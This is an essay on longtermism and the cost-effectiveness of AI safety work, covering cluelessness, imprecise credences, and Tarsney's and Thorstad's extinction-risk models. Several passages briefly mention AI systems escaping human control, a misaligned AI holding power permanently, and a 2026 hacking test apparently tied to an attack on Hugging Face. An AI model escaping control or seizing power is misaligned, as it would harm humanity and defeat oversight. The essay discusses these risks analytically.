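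This reasoning needs a principle of indifference, which gives two possibilities equal probabilities if you have no more reason to believe one than the other. The principle contradicts itself if it is applied without limits. If all you know is that someone will take a book from a shelf, the chance that it is red is a half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but a tenth if you divide them into ten colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be true, since doctors rely on one whenever they interpret a medical trial, and that it clearly applies to the old lady. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

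### Reasons that nobody can weigh

Complex cluelessness arises when we have some reasons to expect one act to have much better long-run effects than another, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is malaria nets. Children who survive will have children of their own, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them. Even if we knew the effect on population, we would still have to decide whether more people would be good or bad for the world. Foreign charity might also weaken citizens' demands for health care from their own governments. These considerations aren't symmetrical, so we can't give them equal probabilities and assume they cancel out.

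One response is to settle on a best guess for every probability and maximise expected value as usual, which Greaves allows may be correct. The alternative is to have imprecise credences. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and someone with imprecise credences has a set of probability functions because the evidence doesn't favour any one of them. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) defends a similar view, on which it is sometimes indeterminate whether one outcome is more likely than another.

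In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) adds the maximality rule for acting on such credences. Under this rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability function in the set. He compares giving to the Against Malaria Foundation with giving to Make-A-Wish, which arranges treats for critically ill children.

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose a donation to the nets saves one life, and ignore the much smaller direct benefit of a wish. Suppose extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ lives, Bostrom's low figure, and we can't tell from the evidence whether the nets raise or lower the chance of extinction by one in 10¹⁵.

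| Effect of the nets on extinction risk | Lives saved directly | Expected lives saved through the change in risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower it by 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| No change | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Raise it by 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 | −10 | −9 |

If the donor's set includes all three rows, neither donation is better, and the donor may choose either. But the donations aren't equally good. If they were, a small improvement to either would make it the better one, yet the nets could save five lives instead of one and still be worse on the bottom row.

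Mogensen expects the maximality rule to also leave donors free not to fund AI safety. He argues that we have no good evidence that such efforts achieve their ultimate aims, and won't get any soon, because their effects play out over too long a period to observe.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that it would be too pessimistic to think safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed, and that with so much at stake, no plausible degree of imprecision undermines their conclusion. We can test this with their own figures by assuming a future of 10¹⁴ lives, their most cautious estimate, and $1 billion of safety work that changes the risk by 0.001 percentage points but might raise or lower it.

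| Probability that the work lowers the risk | Expected lives saved per $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 45% | −100 million |
| 50% | 0 |
| 50.0125% | 250,000 (the same as malaria nets) |
| 60% | 200 million |

A donor who settles on a 51% probability that safety work helps should fund it, because it then saves 20 million lives in expectation, but a donor whose credence ranges from 45% to 60% can't rank it against the nets. Higher stakes don't settle the ranking, because they multiply the loss at 45% by as much as the gain at 60%. Greaves and MacAskill's answer therefore works only if every reasonable probability that the work helps is above one half.

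The maximality rule has problems of its own. Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 90%. One bet pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, but the rule lets you decline each in turn, because each has a negative expected value on some probability function in the set. A single extreme function can also make an option permissible even if every other function ranks it below an alternative, and it is often unclear which functions belong in the set. Mogensen argues only that the rule is too plausible to dismiss, and is inclined to believe that effective altruism's usual priorities are right.

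Complex cluelessness is also very common. Governments face it when deciding whether to raise taxes or go to war, and people face it when choosing a career. Greaves observes that most of us live with it and would regard constant paralysis as a disorder. Under maximality, a donor may still fund AI safety but can no longer argue that any impartial person must do so.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

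Imprecise credences still require a list of possible outcomes, and the list may leave out some of the most important ones. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that we can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, so we can't assign them values or probabilities. DiGiovanni adds that we can't trust our intuition that a strategy is good overall, because intuition doesn't account precisely enough for factors we are unaware of. DiGiovanni proposes an "unawareness-inclusive expected value" that allows for the missing possibilities, but finds it too imprecise to rank strategies.

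Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that people a hundred years ago could not have imagined most of the existential risks that worry us now. An overlooked possibility can turn a good plan into a harmful one. For example, campaigners who spread knowledge about a dangerous technology may inspire someone to build it.

Missing details don't always prevent a sound estimate. We can give each number on a die a one-in-six chance without listing every place the die might come to rest, because only the number matters. But someone who wants to improve the whole future cares about everyone's welfare in it, which could depend on almost any detail. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a person can reason sensibly with the possibilities she knows about, even if learning of others would change her estimate. This is a good answer for people who accept precise credences. If their plans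 often backfire in unforeseen ways, they can move their probability of success closer to 50%, and anything slightly above 50% may still be enough. It won't persuade those who think the evidence supports only a wide range of probabilities.

A summary of the argument, also titled *Cluelessness*, stresses that the argument doesn't imply that nothing we do matters. It applies only to choosing acts by their total consequences for everyone. A person who can't compare those totals still has reasons to keep promises and care for her children.

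### Whether the expected value exists

In *A case against strong longtermism* (2020), Masrani, then a graduate student in machine learning, argued that expected values over all possible futures are undefined. If so, Greaves and MacAskill's comparison of about three lives saved by malaria nets with 100,000 saved by AI safety fails, because the second number is undefined. Masrani also objected to comparing invented probabilities with figures based on data. A supporter added in the comments that the set of possible futures is infinite and lacks the structure needed to calculate probabilities.

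Another commenter replied that this argument would also make it impossible to plan a Christmas party. The party could go infinitely many ways, since a housemate might walk in and shout any whole number. The host can still estimate how many guests will come, because that requires probabilities only for the number of guests. One can likewise assign probabilities to the number of people alive in a trillion years. Some mathematical sets can't have a probability, but they are so strange that no ordinary question about the future involves one. Good probabilities may be much harder to find for the distant future than for a party, but that is because of limited evidence, which again raises the question of imprecise credences.

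A third participant noted that malaria nets also have endless indirect effects. If such effects make the value of AI safety undefined, they make the value of the nets undefined too, and the comparison no longer favours either.

Part of the objection still holds, because an expected value can fail to exist even when every probability is well defined. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of 10 billion future lives, a 1/4 chance of 20 billion, a 1/8 chance of 40 billion, and so on forever. Each possibility adds five billion to the expected total, so the total is infinite. The same participant, who largely defends longtermism, conceded that anyone who gives some credence to futures with extreme growth can run into this problem, even if they discount later benefits. Setting an upper limit on the size of the future solves it. A rule such as stochastic dominance, which Tarsney has developed elsewhere,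 might also solve it by comparing the options' chances of reaching each level of value.

### How long a difference lasts

Longtermists have a more direct reply to cluelessness in Greaves and MacAskill's point that extinction is a persistent state. To know whether malaria nets will make the year 10,000 better, we would have to trace their effects through eighty centuries of politics and technology, whereas to prevent extinction we have to predict events only up to the time of the danger.

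Tarsney tests how much this reply depends on the difference lasting. The state that people aim for must be better than the alternative, they must be able to make it more likely, and both states must last. Survival and extinction do well on the third condition. A good constitution does worse, because a later government may repeal it, or might have adopted it anyway if no one had done so earlier.

He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would produce 10,000 years of healthy life, which is his unit of value. The other option is to reduce existential risk, and its value in the far future is

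**expected value = Δ*p* × ∫ *v*(*t*) × e^(−*rt*) d*t***

Here Δ*p* is the increase in the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years, and *v*(*t*) is how much better each later year is if it does. Events that make the earlier effort irrelevant occur at a yearly rate *r*. A later catastrophe might destroy humanity anyway, or another civilisation might have arisen in our place. The term e^(−*rt*) is the chance that no such event has happened by year *t*, and the integral adds up the years. If *r* is one in 10,000, about 37% of the original difference remains after 10,000 years, but only 0.005% after 100,000.

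Tarsney chooses pessimistic inputs. He assumes that if humanity spent all its effort for a thousand years on surviving that period, it could raise its chance of doing so by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of the work people will do in that time, so it raises the chance of survival (Δ*p*) by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion.

In the simpler version, humanity stays on Earth and each year is worth six billion years of healthy life, or 600,000 units. The million dollars adds 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ units per year, and the total is roughly that yearly figure divided by *r*. In the other version, people start settling other stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around each star. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, so over much of the range of *r*, a tenfold cut makes the total about 10,000 times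 larger.

| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Value if humanity stays on Earth | Value if humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Reducing existential risk beats the health programmes wherever the value is above 1. With space settlement, the rate must be below about one in 7,400 a year, which Tarsney finds plausible but far from certain. Without it, the rate must be below about one in 80 million, which is extremely demanding. Persistence therefore helps longtermists, but with these inputs they also need either space settlement or an extraordinarily stable civilisation.

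The result also depends heavily on Δ*p*. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate implies that $1 million of AI safety work lowers the risk by one in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. If humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years rises by the same amount, AI safety beats the health programmes even on Earth alone, at any later rate below 0.6% a year. For someone who accepts their estimate, how quickly effects fade matters much less than whether the estimate is right.

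Tarsney also averages over the uncertainty. Someone who gives only a one-in-a-thousand chance to space settlement, and then a one-in-a-thousand chance to a rate of one in a million or less, should still value the longtermist option at about 47 units. He concludes that the case holds for people willing to rely on such small probabilities, but suggests they may have reason to plan for thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

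### When safety work may backfire

Tarsney treats Δ*p* as positive and sets aside any harmful side effects. That is reasonable for a survey of dangerous asteroids, which is unlikely to raise the risk of an impact. It is much less obviously reasonable for AI safety work, because safety researchers often work on the systems they fear, and other people respond to what they do.

The founding of AI companies is the hardest case. OpenAI's founders in 2015 and Anthropic's in 2021 both said they wanted advanced AI to be safe and to benefit humanity. A company run by people who take the danger seriously can study the most capable models, show that precautions are affordable, and advise governments. But it also brings more money and talent into the race and pressures its competitors to move faster. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he complained that safety work can't withstand that pressure. There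 are serious reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, so the case fits Greaves's description of complex cluelessness.

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and a new company's research would avert one would-be catastrophe in ten, which alone would lower the risk to 9%. The company still helps if faster competition raises that remaining risk by a twentieth, to 9.45%, but does harm if competition raises it by a fifth, to 10.8%. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the company saves 550 billion lives in expectation in the first case and loses 800 billion in the second. The permanence of extinction increases the possible benefit and the possible harm by the same factor, and it isn't evidence about which case is real.

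Research can have the same double effect on a smaller scale. A company may learn of a danger in time from a test that measures how well a model can hack, but the test also gives engineers a score to improve. OpenAI's security tests of July 2026 led to the attack on Hugging Face but also to better isolation of later tests, so even with hindsight it is hard to say whether the July tests made the world safer.

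These doubts apply less to some safety work. Isolating dangerous tests from the internet affects the race, at most, by slowing a company down slightly. Researchers can also check some results now, as Anthropic did when it compared newer models with Mythos 5 in a simulated version of one incident. Mogensen is therefore too pessimistic about evidence for the near-term part of the work. But such tests measure how a model behaves in a particular setting, and can't show how fast the race would have gone if the company had never existed.

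People who count only those alive today can ignore most of the cluelessness about later centuries, but they still have to consider whether a company is speeding up a dangerous race, because that would put living people at risk too.

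## How much value a reduction in extinction risk protects

Even if safety work reliably lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, its value depends on what happens to humanity afterwards. If people survive advanced AI and then die out in an engineered pandemic a century later, the work has added a hundred years to humanity's future, not a billion. David Thorstad concludes from this that the higher the risk of extinction, the harder it is to show that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

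Thorstad set out the argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and later published a revised version as *High risk, low reward*. Toby Ord, a leading longtermist, devised the model behind it and included a short version in an appendix to his book *The Precipice*. Thorstad also credited Thomas Adamczewski, who wrote a longer exposition as a student in 2017, but Adamczewski said in the online discussion of the 2022 paper that the model is entirely Ord's. Thorstad accepts expected-value reasoning and total utilitarianism for the sake of argument, so a longtermist can't avoid the result by rejecting the ethics it assumes.

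### If the risk never falls

The simplest version of the model assumes that every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of existential catastrophe, *r*. It also assumes that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

Humanity then has a 1 − *r* chance of surviving the present century, a (1 − *r*)² chance of surviving the next one too, and so on. The expected value of the whole future is

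***v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r***

The future is worth 999*v*, or the value of almost a thousand centuries, if the risk is 0.1% per century, but only 4*v* if the risk is 20%. Many people who worry about existential risk give figures close to 20% for this century. Ord's estimate is one in six, and the median answer at a 2008 conference in Oxford was 19%.

Now suppose that safety work cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks as they were. The work makes a difference only if a catastrophe would have happened this century and the work averts it, which has a probability of *fr*. In that case humanity gets the present century, worth *v*, plus everything after it, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Those add up to *v*/*r*, so

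**value of the work = *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv***

Halving this century's extinction risk adds half a century's worth of value, whatever the starting risk. If *v* is the value of one century of human life and the risk in later centuries stays at its original level, halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 4.5*v*, and halving it from 2% to 1% raises the value from 49*v* to 49.5*v*. Removing this century's risk altogether adds no more than *v*.

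This is still the product Δ*p* × *V*, where *fr* is the reduction in risk and *v*/*r* is the value at stake. A higher risk gives safety workers more catastrophes to avert, but it also shortens the future they protect. If we measure their success in percentage points instead of as a fraction of the risk, a higher risk only makes their work less valuable. Lowering the risk by one point is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 2% per century and 0.05*v* when it is 20%.

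On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, with ten billion in each century, AI safety work saves a life for $1. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, *v*/*r* is only 50 billion lives, about six times the number of people alive today, and the cost rises to $2,000 per life. That is still half the cost of saving a life with malaria nets, but an error by a factor of two in any input would be enough to make the costs equal.

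Lowering the risk in later centuries as well adds little unless the reduction is large. If the risk started at 20% per century and an institution founded today cut it by a tenth, to 18%, in every century forever, the gain would be five-ninths of a century. A permanent cut of 90% would be worth 45 centuries, but nobody has proposed an institution that could achieve it.

### If the future keeps getting better

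Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because they may hold more people or happier ones. Thorstad therefore lets value grow with time. The tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one under linear growth, a hundred times as much under quadratic growth, and a thousand times as much under cubic growth. Tarsney's model, in which settlers spread steadily through space, would produce roughly cubic growth.

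| Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear growth | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Cubic growth | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* |

Growth raises every figure, and raises them most where the risk is low, because the most valuable centuries are far away and humanity has to survive to reach them. With quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 0.2% should value the same proportional cut about 11,000 times as much as someone who puts it at 20%.

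However, the value of each century might rise very quickly and then level off, rather than grow steadily. One participant in the online discussion pointed out that humanity uses a tiny share of the sun's energy, and argued that a mature civilisation could be worth more than a billion times as much per century as ours. Suppose that after ten centuries, each century is worth a million times as much as the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 11,000*v*, even if the risk stays at 20% forever.

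Thorstad replies that the expansion would need to begin soon, because at that level of risk each century of delay reduces the value by a fifth. He also notes that demographers expect the population to shrink after this century, and that settlers would have to be unusually determined to set off in every direction at once. These are fair reasons to doubt that rapid growth will happen, but they don't show that a high permanent risk would make the future unimportant if growth were rapid.

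### If the danger passes

The most natural way to combine a high risk of extinction today with a vast future is to suppose that the risk will fall. This is called the time of perils hypothesis, after the astronomer Carl Sagan's account of civilisations that invent dangerous technologies "in a flash" and either learn to control them or perish.

To model this, let the perilous period last *N* centuries, each with risk *r*, and let every later century have a much lower risk. V_safe is the value of the future for people who have reached safety. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

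***fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *f* × V_safe**

The term before the plus sign, the gain during the perilous period, is always less than one century. Nearly all the value is in the other term. The work averts a catastrophe with probability *fr*, and humanity must then survive the remaining *N* − 1 perilous centuries before it receives V_safe.

If the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period and 0.01% per century afterwards, V_safe is 9,999*v*. If the danger ends after this century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 9,999*v*, or about 200*v*. If a second perilous century follows, we multiply by 0.8, the chance of surviving it, and get about 160*v*. The table gives the results for longer perilous periods and for higher risks afterwards.

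| Later risk per century | *N* = 1 | *N* = 2 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 27*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

(In the text of both versions, Thorstad attaches the 160*v* to a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and his own table give it for 0.01%.)

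So the danger must be short as well as temporary. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of this year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first person has a 64% chance of surviving and should spend heavily to improve that chance. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

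If the perilous period is short, however, a proportional cut in risk is worth more when the risk is higher, as intuition suggests. One participant in the discussion calculated that this holds as long as *r* is below 1/*N*. With two perilous centuries, the same cut is worth about eight times as much at a 20% risk as at 2%. Thorstad's paradox therefore applies much less to people who expect the danger to end this century or next than to those who expect it to last.

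Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, 10¹⁴ future lives, matches the bottom row of the table, where a risk of 0.01% per century gives an expected future of about 10,000 centuries, with ten billion lives in each. Someone who accepts that estimate and also thinks the risk is 20% today is already assuming a time of perils, in which the risk is high now but will fall far below its current level.

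### Reasons to expect safety

Pessimists usually say that risk is high because technology has become so destructive. Thorstad observes that future technology will probably be even more destructive, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. He examines three arguments for expecting the risk to fall.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a thousandfold drop in risk. If nations united, for example, governments would count the whole world's losses instead of only their own. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity would raise the stakes for them at most twentyfold. Governments could also become more patient, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

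Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, offers an economic argument that Thorstad rates more highly. In Aschenbrenner's model the risk at any time is

**risk = δ × *C*^ε / *H*^β**

where *C* is what people consume, *H* is what the economy produces to keep them safe, and the Greek letters are constants. As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing and they have more to lose by dying. They therefore move workers and research from consumption to safety. If consumption doesn't increase the risk much faster than safety spending reduces it, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero, and humanity has a real chance of lasting billions of years.

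Thorstad objects that the main dangers, AI and engineered pandemics, come from technology and not from consumption. Safety technology can be dangerous too. A machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, so Ord opposes developing such machines now. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that a society divides its resources as well as possible, but real countries leave much of the cost of global safety to one another. These objections weaken the argument but don't refute it, since people do spend more on safety as they get richer.

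The third argument is that settling other planets would protect humanity from any single disaster. It would protect well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk this century at only one in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence able to control Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". One participant in the discussion replied that it would be hard for a pandemic to reach a Martian colony unnoticed, because the colonists would live behind airlocks and monitor their air closely. Thorstad answered that pessimists worry about stranger weapons, such as a virus that infects everyone silently before it kills. Colonies around other stars would be safer because of the distance, but they will probably not exist for many centuries, and a perilous period that long would remove most of the value of reducing extinction risk.

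### Published estimates that leave this out

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applied similar reasoning to well-known calculations. He argued that they used cumulative risk instead of the risk per century, left out other dangers, and relied on mistaken assumptions about population growth.

| Published estimate | Change | Original | Revised | Reduced by a factor of |
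|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: future lives on Earth | 20% risk in every century | 10¹⁶ | 4 billion | 2.5 million |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie: dollars per year of life saved by biosecurity | 20% total risk per century; biosecurity helps only this century | 18–50 | 35,000–100,000 | 2,000 |
| MacAskill: future lives on Earth | Birth rates stay low | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 20–30 billion | About 2 million |
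| Tarsney: extinction risk per century below which the longtermist option wins | Slower space settlement | 1.34% | 0.145% | 9 |

Cumulative risk is the chance that humanity dies out at any time over a long period. Bostrom's calculation of 100 million lives saved depends on a 10⁻⁸ reduction in cumulative risk over a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk must average no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6), which is about 100,000 times lower than the pessimists' 20%.

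People today can't ensure that their descendants face an average risk as low as one in a million per century. If one century carries a 10% risk, humanity would need another 100,000 centuries with no risk at all to bring the average down to that level. Work that lowers only this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ saves about 50 lives in expectation if every later century carries a 20% risk.

Background risk matters even to people who work on a single danger. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion on biosecurity to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that without such a catastrophe, humanity would survive on Earth for a million years with a population of ten billion. But other catastrophes could still kill the people saved by biosecurity. If the total risk is 20% per century, each year of life saved costs 400 times as much.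 Assuming as well that the spending reduces only this century's risk raises that to 2,000 times. The table shows one of their three ways of estimating the biological risk. Thorstad's benchmark for global health charities is about $100 per year of life, so biosecurity goes from clearly better than those charities to far worse.

The same correction applies to AI safety, where it raised the cost from $1 to $2,000 per life. The correction depends on the total risk from all causes, so it holds even though AI is only one of several dangers.

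Thorstad argues that longtermists count how many people Earth or the galaxy could support, and then assume that many will live there. Birth rates in most rich countries have been too low for decades to keep the population steady, and elsewhere they are falling. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if women had 1.66 children each on average, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if nothing killed humanity off. At 1.8 children, the total would be about 30 billion.

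In Tarsney's model, settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad supposes instead that people would fill each new planet, which might take a thousand years, before travelling the five light-years to the next star. This slows the expansion to 0.5% of the speed of light. With this slower expansion, the public health programme is 500 times better at the level of extinction risk where Tarsney's two options were equally good.

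These results depend on assumptions, some better supported than others. We have good evidence about birth rates in this century but very little about those in ten thousand years. The 20% figure is a guess about the present century. Thorstad extends it to every later century to see what follows, without claiming to know that the risk will stay at that level.

### Why a constant risk is hard to believe

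Critics of Thorstad have mostly attacked that extension. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his papers, argues that even a modest constant risk leads to conclusions that look much too confident. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. At that rate, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand years.

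One participant in the discussion of Thorstad's 2022 paper used a sports analogy to explain the error. If you expect a basketball team to win 30% of its games and it wins most of them, it was probably better than you thought rather than repeatedly lucky. Similarly, if humanity survives the next 79 centuries, the risk per century was probably well below 20%, so we should expect a low risk in the 80th.

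Uncertainty about extinction risk can greatly increase the expected value of the future. If you think it equally likely that the risk is 20% in every century and that it is 0.01% in every century, the average risk is about 10%. A future with a constant 10% risk is worth 9*v*, where *v* is the value of one century. But the expected value of the future is the average of 4*v* and 9,999*v*, or about 5,000*v*. Almost all of that value comes from the low-risk possibility, even if you are sure that the average risk is high.

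Uncertainty about the level of risk does not help the longtermist case in this example. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v* if the risk is always 20%, and also if it is always 0.01%, so it is worth 0.1*v* on average. Another participant warned against combining the many catastrophes averted in a permanently dangerous world with the vast future of a permanently safe one. The value is large only if risk is high now and low later in the same world. Longtermists therefore need some credence in this "time of perils", not just general uncertainty about risk.

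### Whether AI could end the danger

Thorstad gives little space to the most important argument for the time of perils, which is that AI might end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk. He mentions it in a footnote and sets it aside as too complicated for one paper. Commenting on Riley Harris's summary of the paper, Larks complained that this argument is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Another commenter, titotal, defended Thorstad's focus on the arguments most common in academic work, but later agreed that AI deserved more than a footnote.

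The argument starts from a difference between ongoing and one-time risks. Nuclear war is possible for as long as the weapons exist, so the cumulative risk grows every year. Creating superintelligence may be a danger that humanity faces only once. If people survive it, they don't have to survive it again each century, and a superintelligence that shares their goals could help them prevent pandemics and wars. In the model, *N* would be 1.

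Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what could keep the risk at 10% per century forever. Once a civilisation has discovered nearly every technology it ever will, it can build defences against all the known dangers without fear of new ones. The risk would then persist only if some threat had no affordable defence, and Dai put the chance of that at perhaps 20%. A commenter on the earlier version imagined AI police enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, and thought humanity had a better than even chance of reaching a stable condition like that.

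This reply is especially strong for AI safety. AI safety work matters most if AI systems become powerful enough to end human control, and systems that powerful are also the most likely to be able to protect people if they are aligned. Someone who fears that a misaligned AI would hold power permanently has little reason to doubt that an aligned one could do the same. The reply supports work on biosecurity or nuclear disarmament much less, unless survivors of those dangers can expect to build such an AI later.

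This argument has weaknesses, though. Destroying a civilisation once is easier than protecting it against everything for a million years. titotal pointed out that if an aligned AI only halved a 20% risk in every future century, the value of the future would rise from 4*v* to 9*v*, which is good but not astronomical. The danger from AI may also recur, since people could keep building new systems, any of which might escape control. And a single authority powerful enough to prevent every disaster might abuse its position, which could itself be an existential catastrophe. None of these objections makes lasting safety very improbable, but together they are a good reason not to assume it.

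### How much credence the argument needs

A longtermist doesn't have to be sure that the time of perils hypothesis is true. The next table keeps Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, with ten billion lives per century. If the hypothesis is true, the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards. If it is false, the risk stays at 20% per century forever.

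| Credence in the time of perils | Expected lives saved per $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800 million | $1.25 |
| 10% | 80 million | $12 |
| 1% | 8.5 million | $120 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 million | $770 |
| 0% | 500,000 | $2,000 |

*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a credence of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's survival, which seems modest. At 10%, AI safety is more than 300 times as cost-effective as malaria nets at $4,000 per life, even assuming no space settlement or digital minds. The estimate of what $1 billion achieves is a much weaker part of this calculation than the assumption about later centuries.

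In answer to this kind of reply, Thorstad grants that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would, on many assumptions, give existential risk reduction astronomical value. But he thinks successive doubts will reduce that value by many orders of magnitude, so no single doubt has to defeat the argument. If longtermists' best option starts out 10¹⁵ times better than its rivals, a credence of 10⁻⁵ in the time of perils reduces that advantage by five orders of magnitude, and doubts about their ethics and the possibility that the future will be bad reduce it further.

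He adds that the risk must stay low after it falls. If it falls to 0.01% but returns to 20% in every tenth century, the safe future is worth about 49 centuries instead of 10,000. Because few quantities in nature rise sharply, collapse and then stay near zero forever, he would, without an argument for the hypothesis, give it a probability of less than one in a million, perhaps less than one in a billion.

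That last figure is hard to defend. A participant who thought even 10⁻⁵ was badly miscalibrated offered Thorstad a bet at 2,000 to 1 that within ten years he would come to consider the time of perils more likely than not. The same person noted that people who survive a shooting or an infection often return to something like their old chance of dying, and that hardly anyone faces a one-in-four risk repeatedly. Others replied that risk might oscillate, or jump rarely and then stay high, and the participant conceded part of the point. Still, the idea that humanity could return to its old level of risk is not bizarre. Ord's estimate of natural risk, one in 10,000 per century, is the same as the later risk in the table. Much larger estimates of the future's value would require humanity to become safer than it has ever been.

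### The reply that depends on small probabilities

Some longtermists defend much larger estimates anyway. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (December 2025), the blogger Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, supposes that there is only a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and only a 10% chance that, if we avert one catastrophe, nothing else would kill humanity before it became safe. Together these assumptions make reducing extinction risk 100 times less valuable. But Adelstein starts from a future of 10⁵² happy people. Even if that figure has only a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, so a 100-fold reduction makes little difference to his argument.

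Adelstein makes a similar reply about birth rates. If there is a 1% chance that people will try to fill the universe, today's low birth rates reduce the expected value by only another factor of 100. He thinks Thorstad would have to show that the probability of a large future falls as fast as its size grows, and that anyone who doubts this even slightly should still assign the future an enormous expected size.

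The two 10% figures are not tiny, so a longtermist can use them comfortably. The 10⁵² figure brings back the reliance on small probabilities. Adelstein also considers futures with exponentially growing numbers of minds, at odds of one in a trillion, and futures with infinitely many, and appeals explicitly to fanaticism. If those futures count, no empirical finding about risk or birth rates can matter, because a large enough number will always outweigh it. One commenter also complained that the argument used to need only a dangerous technology and a large future, but now also needs a technology that can remove all the other dangers, which people who doubt superintelligence won't accept.

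Ord has the same difficulty and is more troubled by it. In comments on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he argued that Bostrom's calculation doesn't require present safety work to lower the risk in distant centuries. It requires only some chance, "say 1 in 1 million", that humanity eventually becomes as safe as the longest-lived kinds of animal, such as the nautilus family, which has lasted about 500 million years. But a one-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁶ lives is worth only 10¹⁰ expected lives, which reduces Bostrom's 100 million lives saved to about a hundred. Restoring Bostrom's figure requires either a much higher probability, which Ord does believe in, or a future with far more lives than Earth can hold.

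The reply works better for Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate. They assumed humanity would last about a million years, and a one-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus is enough to justify that average. Ord still suspected that such estimates might mislead even if they were correct as expected values, since most of the total comes from a few very long futures. He thought a better criticism would target expected value itself.

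Ord also disliked the word "mistakes" in Thorstad's title, which recalls a famous chapter in which the philosopher Derek Parfit criticized common errors in adding up benefits and harms. Thorstad doesn't dispute the moral arithmetic. He changes the assumptions about future risk and population, on which Ord thought people could reasonably disagree. Ord seems right, and his point applies to both sides. Bostrom's stable billion years and Thorstad's endless 20% risk are both assumptions, and switching from the first to the second can reduce the estimated benefit of safety work from 100 million lives saved to 50 lives.

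### What remains for people alive today

Ord noted that if risk stays high, the value of reducing it drops from "overwhelming" to "large" and approaches the value for people who already exist. Thorstad's models don't affect the case based on present lives, because that case doesn't depend on a long future. Thorstad says this too, and in the 2022 paper he cites Shulman and Thornley's work as an example of measures that may be worth their cost for people alive today.

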